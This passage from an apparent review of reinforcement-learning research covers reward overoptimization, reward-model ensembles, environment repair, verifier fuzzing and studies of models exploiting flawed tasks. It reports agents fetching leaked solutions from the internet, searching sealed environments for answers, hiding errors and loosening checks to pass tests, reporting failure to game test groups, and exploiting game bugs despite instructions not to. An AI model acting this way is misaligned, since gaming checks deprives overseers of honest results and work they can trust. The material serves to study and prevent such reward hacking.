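| Bad answer that one model overrates | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.1 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 1.1, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.9 |

The average ranks both bad answers above the good one. The minimum corrects the first mistake and leaves the second.

In their experiments, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled the training data for five much smaller reward models and evaluated the final answers. The five smaller models differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

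They first used the reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Using five reward models instead of one improved the final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the scores still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, but taking the minimum didn't.

In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score from several reward models reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and quality fell. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average score worked about as well as using the lowest score, but it requires choosing the multiple.

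### Errors that reward models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human labels. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five separately pretrained networks. These models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but their scores often differed on the answers a language model produced after training against one of them. The scores differed more between reward models built from different pretrained networks than between those built from the same one.

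Eisenstein and colleagues got the best results by combining reward models that had been pretrained differently. When they used their largest reward models to choose between summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original model 90% of the time with five differently pretrained reward models, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with only one. The five-model results used the average of the models' scores. Using the minimum score instead worked slightly better with smaller reward models on this task, but the researchers found it "inferior to the alternatives" overall.

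Even the most varied set of five shared some errors:

- Language models trained to be helpful wrote about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers that people had compared were lists.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied more from the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short and left out numbers.

All the reward models scored these changes as improvements, so taking the minimum score couldn't have discouraged them. This seems to happen because training moves the language model towards answers unlike any that people compared, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Worst-case training likewise can't discourage a model from using a colour cue that earns reward in every training environment.

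Taking the minimum of the five reward models' scores also requires a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only how much better one answer is than another, so adding the same number to all its scores for a prompt leaves those comparisons unchanged. If one model scored everything 5 points lower than the others, it would always supply the minimum and the other four would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a term to the reward models' training objective that pulls their scores towards zero.

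*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyzes mathematically how errors shared by reward models affect training. Training on the average of more and more reward models approaches the best policy for the true reward if their errors cancel out on average, but the best policy for the biased reward if they share a bias. The result concerns averages, but adding more models with the same bias wouldn't remove that bias when training on the lowest of their rewards either.

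### Irrelevant text and unfamiliar tools

Developers can also vary what a language model observes, much as robotics researchers vary textures. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model as an agent in one text environment and tested it in others. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments). In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text to the agent's observations, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the goals, actions or rewards.

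The experiments used two starting models. The first had trained briefly on WebShop, and the second had also imitated examples from every environment except Sokoban. The table gives the average percentage success rate in the environments where the agent was tested but not trained by reinforcement learning. Tests of the first model leave out SciWorld, where it almost always failed.

| Starting model | Trained in | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with irrelevant text |
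|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| First | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| First | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Second | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Second | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Second | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

Training in one environment made the agents worse in the others. Adding irrelevant text undid part of the damage in all six cases but never raised the average above its starting point. It changed success in the training environment by at most 4 points in either direction, though Liu and colleagues warn that too much added text makes a task hard to learn. Letting the agent reason step by step sometimes had a far larger effect. After training in ALFWorld, the second model's success rate in WebShop was 30.5% with step-by-step reasoning and 1.0% without it.

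This is random variation, with no search for bad cases, and success rates alone can't separate a lost skill from a wrong goal.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two large language models, varies the *harness*, the software that gives an agent its tools and manages its context. Training with four simple harnesses raised average success on a set of coding tasks from about 50% to 66% in three harnesses that the model hadn't trained with. These gains in unfamiliar harnesses are evidence against the model having learned a separate strategy for each training harness, like the conditional policies in Barzdukas and colleagues' experiments. Xiaomi doesn't compare this with training in a single harness, so it's unclear how much the variety contributed.

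### Finding flaws and repairing them

Xiaomi and Zarov et al. both address exploits mainly by repairing the environments. A common flaw in coding tasks is that the agent can find a published solution instead of writing one. Before training, Xiaomi runs a dedicated agent to look for such flaws, then repairs the ones it finds. Xiaomi repeats this process until the agent can't find a successful exploit in any environment.

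This search resembles adversarial environment design, except that the developers use its discoveries to repair the environments before the policy trains on them.

Xiaomi also reviews the model's attempts during training and gives confirmed exploits no reward. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts. Each training step uses about 25,000 attempts, so 2% would be about 500 per step. The 2% figure excludes any exploits that the reviews missed.

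Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during training. In 60 environments, the model could see some of the reference answer, usually in the feedback on its attempts. They also used coding tasks that Xiaomi had released, and found that 519 of 2,698 still contained the solution. The released tasks may differ from those Xiaomi trained on, but the finding shows that flaws can easily survive screening.

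A repair can also lead agents to exploit a different weakness. After Zarov and colleagues removed solutions from the project history in one environment, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched them from the internet. The average score was 0.58 in those sessions and 0.05 in the rest.

Developers can test a verifier before any model trains on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses *fuzzing*, a standard method of finding software bugs by running a program on many unusual inputs. Ray's program generates many kinds of wrong answers, runs them through a lenient verifier and a strict one, and records those that only the lenient one accepts. Lenient verifiers with deliberate bugs accepted 83% of wrong mathematical answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict verifiers accepted none.

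Ray also tested math-verify, an open-source verifier, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. A stricter verifier accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. Neither rejected a correct answer in this test, though a verifier that reads fewer formats is more likely to reject correct answers in practice.

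Repairing a flaw removes the reward for exploiting it, but someone has to find the flaw first. Worst-case scoring, which takes the minimum score across conditions, can penalize exploiting a flaw that nobody has identified, as long as the exploit fails in at least one condition.

### Rewards that resemble a minimum

Neither Xiaomi nor Zarov and colleagues mention taking the lowest score over several versions of a task when they describe how they calculate rewards. The worst-source methods of Zang and colleagues compare whole kinds of data, so they don't do this either. The Xiaomi and Zarov reports can't show what other laboratories do, but both are recent and describe their rewards in detail.

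For some coding tasks, Xiaomi multiplies separate scores for whether the program passes its tests, how good the code is and how the agent went about the work. If all three scores lie between 0 and 1, the product can't exceed the lowest, so one low score limits the whole reward. But all three come from a single version of the task.

For most other coding tasks, a grader compares the solutions that pass the tests and shifts credit towards the better ones. Xiaomi found that models trained without this grader increasingly hid errors and loosened checks to pass the tests, and a pass rate couldn't reveal this poor work. Models trained with the grader made smaller, more precise changes.

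Taking a minimum partly solves a problem that Zarov and colleagues encountered. In a graphics task, 93% of the tests in one visible group passed if the agent's program reported a failure. Programs that always reported failure got about 80% of their score this way and scored 0.71 to 0.76 in total, while the best honest program scored 0.37. One remedy is *Youden's J*, which adds the success rate on inputs that should be accepted to the success rate on inputs that should be rejected, then subtracts 1. The table compares it with other ways of combining the two rates, for a test set in which 93% of inputs should be rejected.

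| Program | Average over all tests | Lower of the two rates | Product of the two rates | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Right 80% of the time on both kinds | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Taking the lower of the two rates removes the reward for a constant answer but still gives half marks for random guessing. In a cryptography environment that multiplied the two rates, Zarov and colleagues calculated that a random guesser would score about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but genuine solution. A worst-case score therefore also needs its zero point set at the score a policy can get without doing the task.

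Zarov and colleagues do use one method from adversarial environment design, a form of prioritized level replay, to choose training tasks. Much like learnability, it favours tasks where the same model's attempts earn very different rewards. It could therefore favour a faulty task if only some attempts find the flaw, as in the sessions where agents fetched solutions from the internet. Zarov and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

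### Looking for answers that aren't there

Repairing an environment doesn't change what a model learned in earlier ones. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave recent coding models 20 hard tasks from three open-source projects, in a sealed environment that contained no solutions. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. Brown and Young's results on early goals make that plausible, but Gui didn't train any models to test it.

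Further training in a sealed environment might not remove the habit of searching for the solution, because a failed search gets the same reward as any other failed attempt. The model loses only the time it spends looking.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) instead puts exploits into text games on purpose, so that a program can detect whenever a model uses one. Most models used the exploits more often as the games got harder, which agrees with Helff and colleagues' findings. Telling the models not to exploit flaws made this less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

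The rates also varied widely between kinds of exploit. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, but exploited a bug in the game's code in 28% of trials. Across four kinds of exploit, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 20.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 9.5%, but their highest rates on any one kind were about equal, at 34.3% and 36%. Each model had only five trials per game, so these figures are rough, but they show that a model's rate on one kind of exploit doesn't predict its rate on another.
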